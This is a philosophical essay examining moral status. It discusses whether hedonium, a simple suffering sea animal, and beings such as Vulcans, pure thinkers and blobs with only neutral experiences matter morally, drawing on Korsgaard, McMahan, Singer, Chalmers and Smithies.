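Korsgaard's theory seems to imply that the block of hedonium is worth nothing. The block isn't alive and has no function, so its pleasure doesn't help it find anything it needs, and there are no right or wrong times for it to feel pleasure. Its being artificial isn't the reason, since Korsgaard says that a conscious machine would be an animal, by her definition, if its feelings guided it to pursue its own functional good. Feinberg would say that the block has no interests unless it wants its pleasure. If Heathwood is right that pleasure consists in wanting the sensation one has, the block does want its pleasure, and hedonium without wants is impossible.

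Suppose someone arranges the same matter to feel agony. If the block of hedonium has no good because it has no function, then nothing can be bad for the block in agony either, and there is no reason to turn it off. This conclusion is much harder to accept than the claim that hedonium is worthless. Korsgaard could avoid the conclusion by saying that whatever feels agony has a point of view from which something is bad. But then whatever feels bliss would also have a point of view from which something is good, so hedonium would have a good after all.

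She could accept this and still say that nobody has to make hedonium. On her view, we owe duties to particular individuals, and if nobody makes the block, there is no one who could complain of missing out. But if a block were already in agony, we could owe it to that block to end its agony. This is probably the best way to combine tethered value with the common reaction to both blocks, but she would have to give up the link between a creature's good and its function.

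The tethered view has more trouble with choices about what to create. Korsgaard compares a world where everyone has enough with an overcrowded and miserable one that contains entirely different people. Since there is nobody for whom one world is better than the other, she denies that either is better in itself. But she thinks that anyone choosing between them would owe it to "whoever gets created" to make the world as good as possible for them, and so should create the first. It is less clear what she can say about choosing between a block in agony and nothing. If the block never exists, nobody is better off. She might say that creating the block would wrong it, but she has explained the creator's duty only as doing as well as possible for the beings that come to exist. Someone who believes in impersonal value can say that the agony would be bad and that this is a reason not to create the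 block.

### Is the animal only where the pain happens?

There may be a position between Nagel's and Korsgaard's, on which the sea animal's pain is bad for the animal, but the animal is only the place where the pain occurs. Critics often say that utilitarians see all animals this way. A review of Korsgaard's book in The New York Review of Books says that, on the utilitarian view, the survival of creatures matters only because they are "vessels" for good experiences. Regan compared this to caring about what is in a cup but not about the cup. An essay in The Philosopher describes the view more sympathetically, saying that a creature's value comes from its capacity for a life that has value in it.

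The middle position is inconsistent if it literally means that the sea animal is only a place where pain occurs. The pain of a burn occurs in a hand, but it isn't bad for the hand, because the hand doesn't feel it. Pain couldn't be bad for the animal either if the animal were only a place. But the position makes sense if it means that the animal feels the pain and has nothing else at stake. We would then have a reason to stop the pain for the animal's sake, and nothing more to want for it once the pain had stopped. McMahan's view of unconnected individuals is close to this.

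People object to being treated as vessels because they care what happens to them. Korsgaard relies on this when she argues that we can't add up what is good for different individuals. In one example, she gives Adam and Bella six units of happiness each. Giving some of Adam's chocolate to Bella would leave him with five and her with nine. The total would rise from twelve to fourteen, but nobody would have fourteen units. Bella would simply be better off and Adam worse off. Korsgaard also agrees with John Taurek, who said he would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five others. He reasoned that each of the six is terribly concerned about what happens to him, and that five deaths are not worse for anyone than one death is for the person who dies.

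The sea animal has no such concern. At most it is averse to what it is feeling now, and it doesn't care which animal it is or what becomes of it. If someone could stop the pain of either one sea animal or five others, tossing a coin would seem perverse. So a person could agree with Taurek about human lives and still think it better to stop five of these pains than one. Korsgaard would answer that the six animals are still separate, and none feels more than its own pain. That is true, but it doesn't show that five pains are no worse than one. In reply to the complaint about vessels, Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a utilitarian can care about each individual's welfare separately and still have more reason to act when more individuals are affected. If he is right, we can add up the pains and still regard each as bad for the animal that feels it.

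The middle position cannot account for Harris's isolated flashes if they belong to nobody. If Frege was right that every pain has a bearer, such flashes are impossible, and every possible pain would be bad for whatever felt it. But if a perception can exist by itself, as Hume thought, we would have to decide whether a pain that hurt nobody was still bad.

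## How much would its suffering count, and may it be killed or replaced?

The sea animal closely resembles McMahan's unconnected individuals, which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears linking them to their own past or future. He suggests that a human foetus may be like this for a while when it first becomes conscious, but his argument is about beings that are like this permanently, as some very simple animals may be.

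### Standing without status

Suppose an unconnected individual is having pleasant experiences. It could continue to exist, or it could cease to exist just as an exact duplicate appears and has the pleasant experiences it would have had. McMahan thinks it makes no difference which happens. He calls such a being replaceable and concludes that it doesn't matter in itself.

Some philosophers hold that a being's well-being matters only because the being does. On that view, if an unconnected individual doesn't matter in itself, its pain doesn't matter either. McMahan rejects this because he thinks it clearly matters whether the individual feels pleasure or pain, and that there is a reason to stop the pain for the individual's own sake. He holds that people have both moral standing and moral status, while plants have neither. He grants unconnected individuals moral standing because their pain matters,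 but not moral status, which belongs only to beings that matter in themselves.

Killing someone can wrong her even if it doesn't harm her. McMahan imagines a person whose remaining life will contain far more bad than good. Death might be better for her, but if she understands this and still wants to live, anyone who kills her fails to respect her. He can't find anything in an unconnected individual that would call for similar respect. He sees almost no distinction between such an individual and its suffering, and he admits that stopping the individual's pain "for its own sake" is little or nothing more than stopping a bad state of consciousness.

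A replaceable being may still matter. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients may have no reason to prefer either, but both patients matter. McMahan could answer that one of the patients will lose something whatever the doctor does, whereas nobody loses anything when a duplicate replaces an unconnected individual. But this shows only that the individual has nothing to lose by dying, and it might still matter while it exists. McMahan regards this distinction as a matter of terminology, but it becomes more important when he uses it to work out how much the individual's pain counts.

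### Adding or multiplying

McMahan thinks there are two basic reasons to prevent a person's suffering. One is how bad the suffering is, which depends on its intensity, duration and perhaps quality. The other is the person's moral status. Only the first applies to an unconnected individual.

He gives an example with deliberately artificial numbers. An unconnected individual faces suffering of –100, a person faces suffering of –90, and we can prevent only one. If only the badness of the suffering counted, we should help the unconnected individual. But if the person's status doubles the strength of our reason to help, preventing their suffering matters as much as preventing suffering of –180 would without the doubling, so we should help the person. Any multiplier above about 1.11 would give the same result.

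Status might instead add a fixed amount to the reason to prevent suffering. If it always added 20, the reason to spare the person would be stronger, at 110 to 100. But preventing a person's pinprick of –1 would then also take priority over preventing pain of –20 in the sea animal, by 21 to 20. McMahan therefore rejects a fixed addition and says that the reason from status must grow with the badness of the suffering. He suspects that adding is then the best way to combine the two reasons. But if the extra reason grows in proportion to the suffering, adding and multiplying give the same result, since 90 + 90 is 90 × 2. They differ only if the extra reason grows faster or more slowly than the suffering.

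In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues that animals have moral standing but a lower moral status than people. He treats status as a multiplier, set at 1 for people and at some fraction for beings with lower status. If an animal has half a person's status, pain of –10 makes the outcome worse by only 5. McMahan would rather avoid fractions, because they imply that pain harms the animal more than it worsens the outcome. He notes that Kagan could instead set the multiplier at 1 for unconnected individuals and 2 for people. This wouldn't affect a choice between two pains, because the ratio between them would be the same. It could affect a choice between preventing pain and saving something that has no status, such as a beautiful landscape.

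Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains that status on this view depends on the psychological capacities an individual has, might have, will have or could have had. So a human who could have developed normally, but never developed more than the capacity to feel, might have a higher status than a sea animal with the same inner life. The same pain would then count for more in the human, and it is hard to see why capacities that never developed should make that difference.

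Kagan also bases moral standing on agency, a premise that the review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) rejects. If standing requires agency, the sea animal may have no moral standing, because it never acts. Its agony would then not matter morally, which is a good reason to reject the requirement.

### Does equal pain count equally?

Singer (2011) argues in *Taking Life* that sentience is enough to entitle a being to equal consideration of its interests. Elsewhere he writes that "pain is pain". David DeGrazia asks how intelligence or sensitivity could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. On this view, often called unitarianism, we should prevent the sea animal's –100 rather than the person's –90.

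The numbers measure only the suffering itself, but pain usually harms a person in other ways too. McMahan points out that it keeps people from doing things that make their lives go well, whereas an unconnected individual misses only some passive pleasures. Suffering can also damage the rest of a person's life, as sexual abuse in childhood often does. Understanding a pain can make it worse or easier to bear. If the person's suffering of –90 caused a further loss of 30, Singer and DeGrazia could agree, without appealing to moral status, that we should help the person.

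McMahan sets these further effects aside and still finds it hard to believe that the two sufferings matter equally. But he is much less sure when he compares a person with a dog or a chimpanzee. His own worst pain came from kidney stones, and at times he could think of nothing else. He thinks an animal could have almost the same experience. Suppose a stranger who could relieve either McMahan or the animal tosses a coin and helps the animal. McMahan thinks he could complain that the stranger should have favoured a fellow human being, or that pain has worse effects on a person. He doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

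This example also makes it harder to discount the sea animal's pain. While the pain filled his mind, McMahan's experience was probably much like that of an unconnected individual, since he wasn't planning or reflecting either. He had a life to go back to, but that is one of the further effects he has set aside. He considers the possibility that suffering matters less in beings with no moral status, or almost none, and equally in all others. But then the importance of a pain would fall sharply at some low level of mental complexity, even if the pain felt the same just above and just below that level.

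McMahan doesn't settle on that position. He argues that the reasons against killing and against causing suffering aren't fundamentally different, so if moral status affects one, it should affect the other. He is finally inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's, though he can't believe it matters much less. He is left with "the uncomfortable sense that much remains to be understood".

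His argument from killing is not very strong. Killing a person is wrong partly because it overrides her will about her own life, and the ability to form such a will depends on the capacities that give people their status. Those capacities don't make a pain hurt more. Also, if status rises gradually with mental capacity, a brilliant person's toothache would seem to count for more than anyone else's. McMahan acknowledges that such views conflict with widely accepted ideals of human equality. So when everything else is equal, Singer and DeGrazia have the better case, and the sea animal's pain should count in full.

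### Killing a being that has no plans

Singer traces the idea of replaceability to the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who joked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. If people stopped eating pork, farmers would stop breeding pigs. So perhaps killing a happy pig does no harm overall if another happy pig replaces it.

Singer says that whether a utilitarian should accept this depends on whose good counts. On the "total" view, we should produce as much good as possible, including by creating new beings to enjoy it. On the "prior existence" view, we should consider only beings who exist or will exist whatever we decide, so the new pig's happiness can't make up for the loss. Singer thinks the prior existence view fails in other cases, such as climate change, where our choices affect which people will be born.

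Singer argues that beings who are conscious but not self-conscious are replaceable. Such a creature falls asleep without expecting anything and wakes unaware that it existed before. From the perspective of its awareness, being painlessly killed in its sleep and replaced by another creature would be no different from waking up. A sleeping person may want to finish a degree or have children, and a replacement doesn't satisfy those wants. Singer accepts that the argument must also apply to humans with similar minds. He imagines parents rearing clones of their children as organ donors, with minds that never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until someone kills them for their organs. Anyone who relies on replaceability to defend eating meat will find it hard to object to this.

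According to one reply published with Singer's chapter, an animal can want something in the future without having any idea of itself. A cow walking to greener grass wants to get there, and killing it on the way frustrates that want. This is a good objection to treating cows as replaceable, but it doesn't apply to the sea animal, which wants nothing in the future. Even if its pleasure includes wanting the present sensation, as Heathwood would say, that want lasts only as long as the pleasure, so a painless death leaves no want unsatisfied.

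Tooley argues in *Abortion and Infanticide* that a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is such a subject (quoted in Confluence's *On Defining the Right to Life*). He connects having a right to something with being able to want it, and a being that has no idea of continuing to exist can't want to continue. On this view, the sea animal has no right to life, and Tooley accepts that newborn babies don't either. Even if he is right, there could be other reasons not to kill the animal, such as the pleasure it would have had.

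### Time-relative interests

Many philosophers think that death is bad for someone in proportion to the good life they lose. This implies that the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence, which McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, finds hard to believe. He proposes that the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely the being is now psychologically connected to itself at that later time. He calls this a time-relative interest. A twenty-year-old has less life ahead than an embryo but is far more closely connected to her future, so her death is a greater misfortune. An individual with no psychological connection to its future has, on this account, no interest in continuing to live.

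McMahan recognizes that the account has a problem when an animal's future is bad. Suppose an animal will soon die painlessly unless we save it. If we do, it will have a few happy days, then five years that are neither good nor bad, then weeks of intense suffering. Its present interest in avoiding that distant suffering is weak, so the account seems to imply that we should save it, which would be cruel.

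Elizabeth Harman objects to the time-relative interest account in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011). In her example, a horse called Tommy can either have an operation that will make him suffer for two weeks or go without it and suffer far worse in five years. Harman thinks the account wrongly favours leaving Tommy untreated. McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years either way, so his future interest in avoiding the worse suffering counts too. This answers Harman's example, but it doesn't apply to the dying animal, which will have the later interest only if we save it.

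McMahan's solution is to treat the continued life of an unconnected animal like the creation of a new one. Many people think we have a reason not to create a life that would be bad, but no reason to create one that would be good. If we apply this to the sea animal, a future of pain is a reason to let it die, but a future of pleasure is no reason to keep it alive. Killing a contented sea animal would then be no worse than failing to breed one, and nobody would need to replace it. McMahan also considers a weaker version, in which we have some reason to create or prolong a life that would be good.

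McMahan has since moved further from the idea that an unconnected being has nothing at stake. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), he argues that a conscious foetus has a very weak interest in its future simply because the same mind will continue. He uses a thought experiment from Bernard Williams to support this. Suppose you learn that over the next hour you will lose all your memories, beliefs and desires, though your brain will stay conscious, and that someone will then torture you. It seems reasonable to be afraid. If continuity of consciousness alone can justify this fear, the sea animal may also have a small interest in its future, provided that its consciousness continues from one moment to the next. But the person in Williams's example can think about the future, and it isn't clear that conclusions drawn from her fear apply to a creature that can't.

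McMahan now says that a being can have interests and moral status and still be replaceable, if its interests are weak and its status is low. He also rejects Singer's explanation of why people are not replaceable, which is that satisfying a newly created desire only offsets the negative value of creating it. If that were true, satisfying desires could never make a life good, only prevent it from being bad. McMahan relies instead on moral constraints against killing, which are stronger for beings with higher status. Pluhar (1990) had already concluded that utilitarians can't escape the replaceability argument, even for people. If that is right, a utilitarian can't explain what is special about the sea animal by saying that it alone is replaceable.

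### Twenty minutes, or ten and ten

Suppose a sea animal could either have twenty pleasant minutes, or die painlessly after ten and be replaced at once by an exact duplicate that has the other ten. The pleasure is equally intense throughout, and each minute is worth one unit. The table shows what different views imply about replacing the first animal.

| View | Lost when the first animal dies | Added by the second animal | Is replacement worse? |
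|---|---|---|---|
| All pleasure counts, whoever has it | 10 | 10 | No |
| Only beings who will exist whatever we choose count | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Future pleasure is no reason to create or prolong an unconnected life | 0 | 0 | No, and nor is killing without replacement |
| The first animal has a weak interest in its own future | Slightly more than 10 | 10 | Slightly |

It would matter a great deal whether one person lived for eighty years or two people lived for forty each, because people have plans and relationships that take time. The sea animal has no plans or relationships, its second ten minutes don't build on the first ten, and it isn't aware that they belong to the same life.

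We might think it fairer for two people to suffer for ten minutes each than for one to suffer for twenty. By the fifteenth minute, the person suffering for twenty would be exhausted and would remember the earlier pain. The sea animal remembers nothing, so its fifteenth minute is no worse than its first. Someone could still say that it is unfair for one animal to have all the pain, but neither animal could be aware of having had more than its share.

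### What should we count?

We could count the beings that suffer, the moments of suffering, or the amount of suffering, measured by intensity and duration. Counting beings gives one sufferer in the first case and two in the second, although the pain is the same. It also requires us to know whether the sea animal is one subject throughout its life or a new subject at each moment.

Counting moments is no better unless we take their length into account, because dividing twenty minutes into 12,000 tenths of a second instead of 1,200 seconds doesn't add any pain. If we multiply the intensity of the pain in each moment by the moment's length, the total is the same however we divide the time. For an animal with no memory or plans, this seems the best of the three measures.

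It does assume we can add pains together. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether well-being is the kind of thing that has a sum. We can add the masses of two objects, but the hardness of a diamond and the hardness of talc don't seem to have a sum. Korsgaard objects to adding up what is good for different individuals because nobody has the total. But the sea animal never experiences the total of its own pain either, since by the twentieth minute it has forgotten the first. Anyone who thinks twenty minutes of its pain are worse than ten already accepts a total that nobody experiences. Korsgaard could reply that all twenty minutes are at least bad for the same animal. That is a real difference, but a small one if the animal has no stake in its own future.

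Even with this measure, we need to know how many pains occur at once. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) ask in *Counting subjects* whether some animals contain more than one conscious subject. If an octopus contained nine, one for its central brain and one for each arm, we might be wrong to count it only once.

They compare two ways of finding out. The first begins with people who have lost one half of the brain and are still conscious. Each half is therefore probably enough for consciousness in a "split-brain" patient, whose two halves surgeons have largely disconnected. If the patient can't use information from both halves together in speech and reasoning, there may be two subjects. This method doesn't work for octopuses, because nobody knows of anything like a single arm that is conscious by itself.

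The second way is to look for separate minds first, and then ask whether each is conscious. A severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinprick, but a paralysed person's legs can do the same even when the person feels nothing in them. In an intact octopus, the central brain can use vision to guide an arm through a maze, which suggests that the arm is not a separate mind. Gottlieb and Fischer find no evidence that the arms are conscious. Gottlieb's *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* puts the probability of nine subjects at 0.025 at most. If the only alternative is a single subject, the expected number of subjects is at most 1.2.

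Neither method would help much with the sea animal. It doesn't speak or reason, so we couldn't test whether it uses two pieces of information together, and its mental life may contain too little for us to tell whether it has one mind or two.

Counting subjects can also give odd results when minds overlap. In *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, and there is one painkiller. Manuel will later split into two people. On one theory of personal identity, both of those people already share his body, so giving him the painkiller would help two people instead of one. But that seems no reason to prefer him, because there is only one migraine in his body, just as in Jimena's.

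If two otherwise separate people could share a single pain, counting it once might seem unfair, because it could frighten both of them and disrupt both their lives. Two sea animals that shared a pain would have no fear of it and no plans for it to disrupt, so counting it once seems more reasonable for them.

The number of subjects in a brain could also affect how we compare species. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules discuss the possibility that a person's brain has conscious parts whose experiences the person can't access. Human brains would probably have more of these parts than animal brains, so some people have suggested giving humans more weight. But the extra parts would add suffering only if they could feel bad.

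There may not even be a definite number of subjects to count. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that there could be seven-eighths of a subject, or something indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers several ways for utilitarians to deal with minds that blur together or contain smaller minds, and finds none especially promising. If two sea animals in separate tanks are both in pain, there are two pains. If a few nerve fibres joined them, we could still measure how long the pain lasted, but might not be able to say whether there was one pain or two.

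## Does experience matter when nothing feels good or bad?

The sea animal feels pain and has almost nothing else in its mind. Philosophers have also imagined beings of the opposite kind, which are conscious but never feel good or bad. If any of these beings has moral status, moral status doesn't require the capacity to feel good or bad. The table lists four of them, roughly from the richest mind to the simplest.

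| Being | Thinks | Perceives | Has goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | yes | yes | yes |
| Pure thinker | yes | no | perhaps, about what to think |
| Extreme Weather Watcher | yes | yes | no |
| Being that only sees a colour | no | barely | no |

### Vulcans

A philosophical Vulcan, as Chalmers uses the term, consciously sees, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, joy or fear. It may still try to advance science or help those around it, because it judges that these things matter. Chalmers takes the name from Star Trek, but the characters there don't fit his definition, since Mr Spock has some human emotions and the other Vulcans have emotions that they have learned to control. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, comes about halfway,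 because she still has plenty of good feelings.

Chalmers wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, but he thinks it would be wrong to kill one. He imagines a runaway trolley that can be sent down either of two tracks. With one ordinary human on the first track and five zombies on the second, he would save the human. If the five were Vulcans instead, he would save the Vulcans. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. If the choice were between one human and one Vulcan, the joy or suffering ahead of the human might decide it. But he thinks killing the Vulcan would be roughly as serious as killing the human, and far more serious than killing a chicken. In his terms, Vulcans have full moral status, which means they matter as much as ordinary humans and in the same way.

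Chalmers supports this judgment with an argument about people whose best moments are very slightly pleasant and whose worst are very slightly unpleasant. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how losing that last trace of feeling could make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people who feel things intensely, and he thinks that view is monstrous too.

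This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people matter in proportion to how strongly they feel. Someone else might think that any feeling at all gives a being something at stake, and that feeling more doesn't make it matter more. On that view, losing the last trace of feeling makes a large difference because the being then has nothing at stake. Chalmers may need to say something similar, because he suggests that full moral status comes from conscious thought, and a being could have only a trace of that too.

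If every experience feels at least slightly good or bad, as some people think, then Vulcans are impossible. Chalmers replies that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to feel neither good nor bad, and that if experiences can be positive or negative, there should be a neutral point between them. These points seem enough to make Vulcans worth discussing, though a neutral moment in a human life is much easier to imagine than an entirely neutral life.

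In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd discusses David DeGrazia's imagined angels, who do certain things simply because they are right and feel nothing whether they succeed or fail. DeGrazia thinks the angels have nothing at stake because they don't care emotionally about their aims. Shepherd finds this somewhat compelling, since such an angel may be no different morally from a powerful computer that solves moral problems. But he also finds it hard to say that a Vulcan's mental life has no value.

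Even if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, his example doesn't show that consciousness is enough for moral status. A Vulcan scientist has plans that her death would cut short, and perhaps that is why killing her would be wrong. Chalmers thinks that conscious thought and the experience of acting explain his judgment about Vulcans, and he is less sure about beings that only have sensations.

### Is a Vulcan like a rainforest?

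Smithies believes that Vulcans, beings without any capacity for pleasure or displeasure, have no moral status, and he thinks people often fail to imagine them correctly. They may remove bodily pleasures but forget the others. He adapts an example from Fred Feldman, in which an injured motorcyclist has had a powerful anaesthetic and feels no sensations, but is still pleased to be alive. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased about that or anything else. Anyone who pictures a Vulcan as a reserved but dedicated scientist has probably left some feeling in, because a Vulcan would get no satisfaction from its results and feel no warmth towards the people it helped.

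Smithies also distinguishes moral status from moral significance. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable painting just to shorten a journey to work, but he thinks neither has moral status, because they matter only through their effects on beings that do. Our reluctance to kill Vulcans may likewise not show that they have moral status. Chalmers replies that even if a Vulcan's death affected nobody else, he thinks killing it would be about as bad as killing a human. Few people would say the same about burning a painting that nobody would ever see, so the comparison doesn't explain his judgment. But Smithies can reply that the judgment is mistaken and comes from confusing Vulcans with the humans they resemble.

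### The resonance constraint

Smithies would prefer not to rely on intuitions about cases. His main argument uses the resonance constraint, the idea that what is good for someone must appeal to them in some way. According to Peter Railton, who gave the best-known statement of it, something is intrinsically good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Without this condition, he thought, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The constraint doesn't imply that whatever people like is good for them. It also allows that friendship or knowledge could be good for reasons unrelated to anyone's tastes, but not that either could be good for someone who is completely indifferent to it.

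Smithies adapts the constraint to ask which beings can have a good at all:

1. A being is a welfare subject only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
2. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it desires.
3. So a being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure is not a welfare subject.

He assumes that only welfare subjects have moral status and concludes that Vulcans have none. The second step depends on his theory that desire is a disposition to feel, and on the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets nothing out of it. Chalmers objects that Vulcans are not much like this man, because they think their goals are important.

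Suppose a Vulcan doctor believes that curing malaria is important. Smithies would say that if she has no grounds for this belief, it gives her no reason to look for a cure. If she does have grounds, such as the suffering of her patients, those grounds give her the reason and the belief only passes it on. He thinks pleasure is different, because someone can be pleased about a thing for no further reason. Chalmers replies that a similar argument would rule out justified beliefs about mathematics. Reasons for mathematical beliefs also have to stop somewhere, and they might stop at a basic belief or intuition about numbers. Reasons for beliefs about value could stop at a basic belief or intuition in the same way.

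Chalmers has the stronger position, but he needs to show more than that the doctor has reasons to act. Her patients' suffering can give her an excellent reason to look for a cure even if finding one wouldn't be good for her. For her work to make her a welfare subject, her own life must go worse when the work fails. Chalmers can say that it does, because the doctor wants to find a cure and people are worse off when they don't get what they want. Smithies denies that she wants anything, but a person who is still devoted to a cause long after it stopped moving her seems to want it to succeed. However, that person can still have feelings about the rest of her life, and the doctor can't.

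The doctor might also have moral status without being a welfare subject. Mogensen argues that there could be beings whose autonomy we should respect even though nothing is good or bad for them.

Smithies also objects that Chalmers can't explain why Vulcans matter if zombies don't. A zombie could apparently have the same goals and pursue them in the same way. Chalmers says goals seem to be enough for moral status in a conscious creature but not in a zombie, and Smithies thinks this assumes what needs explaining. Smithies's own view treats both alike, since neither can feel pleasure or displeasure. That is an advantage for anyone who is sure that zombies have no moral status. Chalmers isn't sure, so he could give up that claim instead.

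### Conscious motives

Luke Roelofs defends a position between these two called motivational sentientism, which holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. Shepherd sets out Roelofs's argument in three premises: a being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests, its interests must be able to motivate it, and only a conscious being can have the sort of motivation that interests involve.

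Feelings are conscious states that motivate, but a Vulcan's calm, conscious judgment that something is worth doing may also motivate. Roelofs finds the Vulcan example forceful because Vulcans seem to be agents who strive for things and can ask for and offer empathy. But Roelofs doesn't insist that Vulcans have moral status, since it may turn out that nothing can motivate a being without feelings.

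Shepherd doubts the third premise. If a judgment can motivate a Vulcan without any feeling, he sees no reason why the judgment has to be conscious, and zombies would then have as good a claim as Vulcans. Jonathan Birch has suggested that Vulcans differ from zombies because they are consciously aware of whether their projects succeed or fail, even though the outcome doesn't feel good or bad. Shepherd replies that merely registering a fact, such as that the sun is setting, doesn't seem valuable. He also thinks that zombies could unconsciously register whether their projects had succeeded.

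So motivational sentientism can more easily justify counting Vulcans among the beings that matter morally than leaving zombies out. It does explain well why a Vulcan might matter more than a being that only has sensations. The Vulcan is trying to do something, and other people can help or hinder it.

### Thinking without wanting

Chalmers thinks motivational sentientism still excludes too many beings. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensations, no feelings and no motivation to act. The medieval philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man who floats in the air without sensing anything. Chalmers believes killing a pure thinker would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

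Chalmers also imagines a more extreme version of Strawson's Weather Watchers, who perceive and think about the weather but don't hope for sunshine or anything else. Chalmers is inclined to give them moral status as well.

Roelofs could say that a pure thinker is motivated after all, because it wants to think about mathematics. If someone destroys it halfway through a proof it wanted to finish, the killing frustrates a desire, and motivational sentientism can explain why that matters. Now suppose that the thoughts arrive one after another, and the thinker has no desire for the next one. Chalmers isn't certain that such a being is possible. If it is, all it loses by dying is more thinking. Anyone who regards its death as a serious loss must believe that thinking is good for a thinker that is completely indifferent to it, which the resonance constraint rules out.

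Smithies describes a very similar mind and reaches the opposite conclusion. His Blob drifts on the ocean floor, unable to move itself. It has sensations, perceptions and thoughts. When it sees something red, it may even think "That looks red to me." But it is indifferent to red things and to its own continued existence. Smithies argues that we couldn't benefit the Blob by bringing red things closer or harm it by taking them away. He thinks we could damage or destroy it, as we could a plant or a machine, but couldn't wrong it.

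Chalmers says a blob that can consciously think seems to have moral status, perhaps full moral status. The disagreement may come partly from the examples, because it is easier to care about a mathematician than about a lump on the sea floor. The Blob may seem more important if we give it a talent for geometry, and the pure thinker may seem less important if we remember that it doesn't care whether its theorem is true. Smithies's question about what could make things go better or worse for the being is harder to answer than Chalmers's question about whether we may kill it, and we can no longer appeal to goals like the Vulcan's.

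### Seeing blue and nothing else

The simplest cases also remove thought. Kagan imagines a creature that occasionally experiences blue and never experiences anything else. Gottlieb and Fischer imagine Grey, who can see only a uniform, unchanging grey field. Chalmers discusses a blob that occasionally experiences brightness and is simpler than the one Smithies describes. None of these creatures wants its experience to continue or stop.

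Kagan suggests that an experience of this kind may not be enough for moral status. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also doubt that a being has any interests if its mental life is just a stream of random, neutral sensations. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to disagree. He is somewhat attracted to a two-level view, on which any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status. He offers this only as a starting point, and says the view might need further conditions if some animals consciously think, since it would then give them full status too.

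On this view, a sea animal in agony and a blob that sees a glow would both have partial moral status, while a Vulcan would have full status. These levels don't measure how much a particular experience matters, so the result is less odd than it sounds. Chalmers agrees that feeling can greatly affect how well a life goes. So he can say that we should help the sea animal before the blob, although it is unclear what we could do for the blob.

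One suggestion is that the blob's experience is already good for it. On Railton's version of the resonance constraint, what is good for a being depends on what it would find attractive if it were rational and aware, and Chalmers thinks a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive. But a blob that could evaluate its experience would have a very different mind, and it might just as easily be bored. Smithies imagines that an accident is about to leave him in a permanent coma, and he sees no advantage in hearing one monotonous tune for the rest of his life instead.

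Gottlieb and Fischer give another reason to think that Grey's experience could be good for him. Objective list theories say that certain things are good for whoever has them, and these often include knowledge. Some philosophers also think that having an experience is a way of knowing something. If both views are right, Grey has a little knowledge, which is good for him. Gottlieb and Fischer claim only that some combinations of theories make Grey a welfare subject. Smithies would object that knowing random trivia isn't good for someone unless it satisfies their curiosity or some other desire, and what Grey knows seems extremely trivial.

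Being conscious may be good for a creature no matter what it is conscious of. Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, rejects this view. Experiences can be good or bad, so he asks why consciousness itself should count as good. He imagines a philosopher in Hell, where every life is an endless series of pains, fears and failures. She might conclude that consciousness is bad in itself and that zombies are lucky to lack it. We would think she had generalised from an unrepresentative place, but we may be doing the same when we conclude from our own lives that consciousness is good.

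If consciousness were always good for the one who has it, its value could outweigh a mild enough pain. Smithies argues that a creature whose only experience was a slight ache would then have a life that was good for it overall. This is hard to believe. Someone who agrees with Nagel could say that the value of consciousness is so small that all but the faintest aches would cancel it, but then Grey would have almost nothing to lose.

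Smithies accepts that a conscious world may be better than an unconscious one, just as a world full of plants may be better than one containing only rocks and dust. He denies that this makes consciousness good for the creatures that have it. Shepherd makes a stronger claim in *The moral status of conscious subjects*, using a comparison from Lee's paper between a world whose only creature experiences just a slight brightness and a world whose only creature isn't conscious. Shepherd judges that the first world is no better than the second.

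In that chapter, Shepherd argues that a mental life has value only if it includes feeling. On his view, perception and thought can add to the value of an experience that already includes feeling. He compares them to a painter's colours and brushes, which affect the painting but can't produce one by themselves. In his later paper on Vulcans, he is less certain that feeling is necessary, but he still doubts that richer sensations would be enough. If an experience of brightness has no value, he asks, why would adding colours, sounds and textures produce any? He imagines a piece of laboratory-grown brain tissue that has vivid and varied visual experiences and does nothing else. He thinks any interests it had would be like those of a plant.

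Shepherd hasn't ruled out that a rich enough set of neutral sensations could matter, because a collection can have properties that its parts lack. But someone who thinks it would matter should be able to say what the richer set adds. If they say that the being now enjoys what it sees, or is looking for something, they have given it feelings or goals, so it no longer has only neutral sensations.

### A welfare level of zero

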